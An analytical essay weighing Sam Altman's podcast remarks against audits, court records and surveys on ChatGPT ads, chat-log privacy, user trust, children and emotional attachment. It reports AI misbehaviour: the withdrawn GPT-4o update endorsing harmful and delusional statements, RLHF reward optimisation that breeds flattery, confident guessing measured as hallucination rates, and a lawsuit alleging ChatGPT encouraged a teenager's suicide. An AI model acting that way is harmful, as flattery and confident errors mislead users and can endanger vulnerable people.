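An audit of ChatGPT's ads appeared in August 2026. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa set up 91 simulated accounts and ran more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

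Surprisingly, ads were more likely to appear at lower income levels. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so a $50,000 increase would reduce the odds to a bit over a third. Race made no statistically significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule one out. The audit can't explain the income pattern, which might come from advertisers' choices or from differences in the simulated conversations. Three of the researchers discuss the work in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

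Ads could influence the answers even if they appear in a separate box. To test for this, researchers would have to compare answers to the same questions before and after a company starts advertising, or between accounts with and without ads.

### The critics and Altman's replies

NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* makes a similar objection in stronger terms. It argues that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly biased an answer towards a product, because they can't see the training data or the fine-tuning, and that labelling ads doesn't help. This holds for individual users but not for all outsiders, because an audit with enough accounts could detect a large bias without access to the training, though it might miss a small one.

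Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, ran humorous commercials in February 2026 that showed human-like assistants interrupting personal advice to sell something. They ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes Anthropic's policy as excluding both sponsored links beside conversations and product placement within them. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised during the Super Bowl, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* cites an analysis of social media in which Anthropic's ads got the warmer response.

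Altman called the commercials dishonest and said OpenAI would never run ads like that. In an interview transcript on StationLM, he says that if the company did, "people would rightfully stop using the product". He also defended ads as a way to give AI to people who can't pay for it.

He has the stronger case on the narrow question, since the audit found nothing like what the commercials showed. But the threat of users leaving only protects them from abuses they can detect. It would deter a company from letting its chatbot interrupt a conversation about someone's mother with a sales pitch, but would do much less to stop the chatbot from slightly favoring one hotel. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, about half of the people who saw a disclosure still missed the product placement.

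### The *New York Times* case and the privacy of conversations

The privacy dispute Altman discussed on the podcast arose from a copyright case. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used millions of its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT could reproduce some of them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs, including those from conversations users had deleted. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. The order applied to free users and individual subscribers but not to Enterprise or Edu customers.

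The newspaper wanted the logs as evidence because they might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles, or people using the chatbot to get around its paywall. Someone who had done that would have a reason to delete the chat. Altman called the request an overreach and hoped the dispute would make people realise how much privacy matters when they confide in an AI. Earlier that month he had proposed an "AI privilege", under which talking to an AI would be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer.

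Both sides had a point. Courts often require companies to keep potential evidence, and this order required OpenAI only to store the chats, not to publish them or give them all to the newspaper. But it covered a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case and who reasonably thought that deleting a conversation would erase it.

In June 2025, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's first challenge to the order. The blanket requirement ended by agreement that autumn, and OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved.

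In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI had suggested a sample of that size when the plaintiffs wanted 120 million, but later argued that it should release only chats that a search showed to be relevant. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. For users in the sample, handing over their chats went further than the storage Altman had objected to on the podcast, although removing names and limiting access to the lawyers and experts in the case reduces the risk.

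American law still doesn't appear to offer the protection Altman wanted. There is no general legal privilege that lets people keep their conversations with AI out of court. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents a criminal defendant had produced with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and its privacy policy gave the defendant little reason to expect confidentiality. That same month, a federal court in Michigan treated a woman's work with ChatGPT as protected preparation for her case, in which she was representing herself. Existing rules can therefore sometimes protect an AI conversation, depending on why the person had it.

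OpenAI's privacy promises can't substitute for a legal privilege, because a company's policy doesn't override a court order. A privilege would restrict what courts could demand, but OpenAI could keep using the same conversations to choose ads unless the privilege came with a duty of confidentiality like a doctor's.

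## What Altman said about trust and parenting, and what studies of users show

### A remark about advertising

While explaining how ChatGPT might one day carry ads, Altman said that people have "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT", which he found interesting because "AI hallucinates". He added, "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much." NDTV read this as a warning to users but quotes no warning from him. In context, "should" sounds more like surprise, as he was comparing ChatGPT with web search and social media, where "you can kinda tell that you are being monetised".

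Altman claimed that people trust ChatGPT a great deal, and more than its accuracy justifies. Surveys can measure how much people trust it, but judging whether they trust it too much also requires evidence about how often ChatGPT is wrong and whether people notice.

### How many people trust ChatGPT

Altman gave a version of his evidence in October 2025, when he told Conversations with Tyler that users consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, even when its errors were a much bigger problem. He didn't name a survey. He said this was because people were, he hoped, paying for ChatGPT, and because it was at least trying to give them the best answer.

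The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people from 5 June to 15 July 2025, and the episode came out in the middle of that period. ChatGPT was the most trusted AI system in the survey, but only 29% of people said they trusted it. That was 12 points more than distrusted it, so over half neither trusted nor distrusted it. In Britain, more people distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it.

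Other surveys use different questions. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, uses data from the polling company Morning Consult, which asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing". Someone could answer yes and still expect plenty of mistakes. In *How people are using AI while trust lags*, Verasight asks directly about correct information, though for AI in general. Government Technology reports a similar survey by the communications firm Proof Strategies.

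| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight | 1,000 people, April 2025 | How often can you trust AI to be correct? | 38% said most of the time or more; 51% said some of the time |
| Reuters Institute | About 2,000 people in each of six countries, June–July 2025 | Do you trust ChatGPT? | 29% yes; net +12 |
| Proof Strategies | 1,501 US adults, November 2025 | Do you trust AI searches to give reliable information? | 37% yes |
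| Laughlin | 28 countries, monthly samples of 700 to 5,000, to April 2026 | Do you trust ChatGPT to do the right thing? | Net +18 in the US, +80 in Nigeria, +3 in Canada |

The two American results on accuracy are almost the same, and neither is "very high". Altman's claim fits chatbot users much better. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of chatbot users trusted the news they got from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The survey can't show whether using chatbots makes people trust them or whether more trusting people are more likely to start using them. Either way, a chief executive who hears mostly from users will see more trust than a pollster who surveys the general public.

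In the United States, too, chatbot use has risen while trust in AI has fallen, so usage figures are a poor measure of trust. Morning Consult found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and that the share who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. The Pew Research Center (2026) also found that about half of American adults use chatbots and that deep scepticism is common, including among younger adults.

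### Whether people notice wrong answers

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions were to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to express as much doubt as the model's internal probabilities implied.

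This is good evidence for Altman's second claim, because it compares what people believed about particular answers with whether those answers were right. But the models are now old, and if accuracy has improved faster than people's confidence, the gap will have narrowed.

How often a model guesses matters here, because a confident guess gives the reader no reason to check. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

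The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% means it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and declines to answer about 16. At 4%, it would give about two wrong answers. The rate also doesn't show which model makes more errors in total unless their accuracy is similar. A model that gets 90 questions right makes about six errors at a rate of 59%, while one that gets 30 right makes seven at a rate of 10%.

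These questions are hard, so the results don't measure how often ChatGPT will be wrong about everyday questions, such as a recipe. They do show that Altman's worry still applied to OpenAI's leading model 17 months later, and that a competitor had largely avoided the problem.

### Social media and the too-agreeable chatbot

Altman's comparison of OpenAI's too-agreeable models to feeds that serve people's momentary wants is a good one because of how companies train chatbots.

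Part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices. In a common formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly.

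Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a blunt, accurate one 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores about 0.4 higher, and a chatbot that simply maximises its score will flatter everyone, including the 40% who preferred the blunt answer. Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

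Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would choose. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that Altman had in mind on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it four days later. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, the company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The podcast returned to the incident in its second episode.

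Withdrawing one update didn't remove the cause of the sycophancy. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would require companies to substantially change how they develop and train models. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, said that a model tuned to be sycophantic stays that way even with its memory feature off, and that maintaining a separate, more direct model is too expensive.

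Sycophancy also complicates the surveys of trust, since people may trust a chatbot partly because it is sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with 1,604 people that participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated their answers as better. These models also left participants more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it.

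OpenAI says it has chosen a different goal from social media companies. The Next Web (2026) reports Altman's remark that TikTok's algorithm is "too powerful" and quotes OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it cares more about whether users have done what they came for than about how long they spend. That is a better goal, but people who came for reassurance may feel that a flattering answer gave them what they wanted. Longer use can also bring in more money now that OpenAI sells ads by the click or by the thousand views.

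Users can push in the same direction. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and its release in August 2025 set off an outcry over its persona. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout", and the company brought the old model back. Some of those users probably just missed a writing style they liked, but others were grieving for something closer to a companion. Altman had predicted such attachments on the podcast less than two months earlier.

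### "My kids will never be smarter than AI"

Altman said that after the first few weeks, he had moved on from asking ChatGPT about the basics of childcare to asking about developmental stages. He also said, "My kids will never be smarter than AI," but he expected their generation to be "vastly more capable" than his own and not to mind the comparison with AI.

PC Gamer replied that people who let AI write everything for them from the start may never learn to write coherently. Both predictions could be right, because people who can do more with a tool may still become less able to work without it. Ying Xu, an education researcher at Harvard, says in Freedman's article that an AI companion that asks children questions can improve their comprehension and vocabulary, but can't fully reproduce the conversation and relationships through which they develop language and social skills. Nobody can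 yet test the effects over a whole childhood, because ChatGPT is only four years old.

Altman expected some harm from parasocial relationships with chatbots. He said that society would "have to figure out new guardrails" but was confident that it would manage. TechRadar's columnist objected that Altman seemed to be disclaiming responsibility for a problem that OpenAI was creating, and that he offered no solution.

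The objection is fair to what Altman said, and stronger than the column makes it, because about 15 minutes later he cited social media as a technology that had harmed its users. Society has had about twenty years to mitigate that harm, and he evidently didn't think it had succeeded. A legislature may also need years to require a change that OpenAI can make to ChatGPT in a week.

Altman got into trouble over the subject again in August 2026, when he called a daily AI podcast about your kids a "cool use case" for ChatGPT. *Sam Altman says a 'cool use case' for ChatGPT* (Van Leuven, 2026) described the replies as brutal. Angry replies on social media can't show what most parents think, but Morning Consult's survey suggests that these weren't far from American opinion. The share of adults who expected AI to be bad for children and young people over the next five years was 14 points larger than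 the share who expected it to be good.

### Asking a chatbot about a child

In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 20% of those who used chatbots had asked one for medical advice, according to The Next Web (2026). The figure covers all adult chatbot users, not just parents asking about their children.

Parents apparently can't rely on their own impression of ChatGPT's answers. In *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024) gave 116 parents texts on subjects such as infant sleep and nutrition, some from health professionals and some from ChatGPT. The parents saw little difference between them, and where they did see one, they tended to rate ChatGPT's text as more trustworthy. They would therefore have had trouble telling if ChatGPT's advice was bad, though the study doesn't show that it was.

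Tests of accuracy give very different results depending on the question. Barile, Margolis and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 published cases in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Large Language Model in Pediatric Case Studies* (2024). It got 72 diagnoses wrong, and another 11 were too broad to count as correct. But journals publish cases because they are difficult, and the model dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT handles common problems such as nappy rash, or of what a 2026 model can do.

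The more lasting problem may be how users and models communicate. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. When the language models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Users left out important details and sometimes missed the right suggestion when the model made it.

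The scenarios weren't about children, and newer models may ask better follow-up questions. Still, the finding matters for parents, because a baby can't describe its symptoms and the chatbot depends on what a tired adult thinks to mention. Altman's questions about developmental stages are much safer, since baby books cover the same information and a slightly wrong answer rarely does harm.

### Attachment, teenagers and the courts

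Most people don't use chatbots for company. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey found that 7% of people had used AI for social interaction, for example as a friend or adviser, in the previous week. The figure was 13% among those aged 18 to 24 and 4% among those aged 55 and over.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure is only a rough guide because OpenAI both chose the definition and did the counting, but it is enough to support Altman's prediction that some users would form such relationships.

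It is harder to establish whether the attachment does harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 adults who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

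Chatbots are already common among American teenagers. Pew surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% used them, though only about half of parents said their teenager did. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. A third of the users had discussed something serious with an AI companion instead of a person. These surveys measure how common the behaviour is, but they can't be used to distinguish teenagers who are trying out a novelty from those who have nobody else to talk to.

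Court cases provide details that surveys lack. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. This was well before Altman's prediction, although Freedman dates what appears to be the same death to 2025. Setzer's mother sued the company in October 2024. A judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

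In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to sources of help. On the day of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This weakness is serious because the people most attached to a chatbot are likely to have the longest conversations with it.

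A complaint presents one side, and a settlement doesn't establish cause. Chat logs can still show exactly what a system wrote to a vulnerable child, which no survey can. But they can't show how often such conversations happen or how many other teenagers a chatbot has steered towards help.

### What OpenAI has done for minors

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the teenager's account gets stricter limits on content such as graphic material and romantic role-play. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory or voice mode, the feature Altman had said kids love. If the system detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents. Parents otherwise can't read the conversations.

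These controls work only if the parent knows about the account and the teenager agrees to link it. Teenagers can also sign out or open another account. Many parents in Pew's survey seemed unaware that their children used chatbots, so optional controls were bound to miss many of the families that needed them.

In January 2026, OpenAI began to roll out a system that estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed and when the person is active. Accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 get the teenage protections automatically. This deals with much of the problem of unaware parents, but the system has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the minors, and an adult it misjudges may have to prove their age by submitting a selfie to a verification company to get the normal service back.

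Governments have also started to act. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Altman was right that society would look for guardrails, but the first ones came after children had died, and OpenAI could have made the changes that several of the most important ones depended on before anyone sued.
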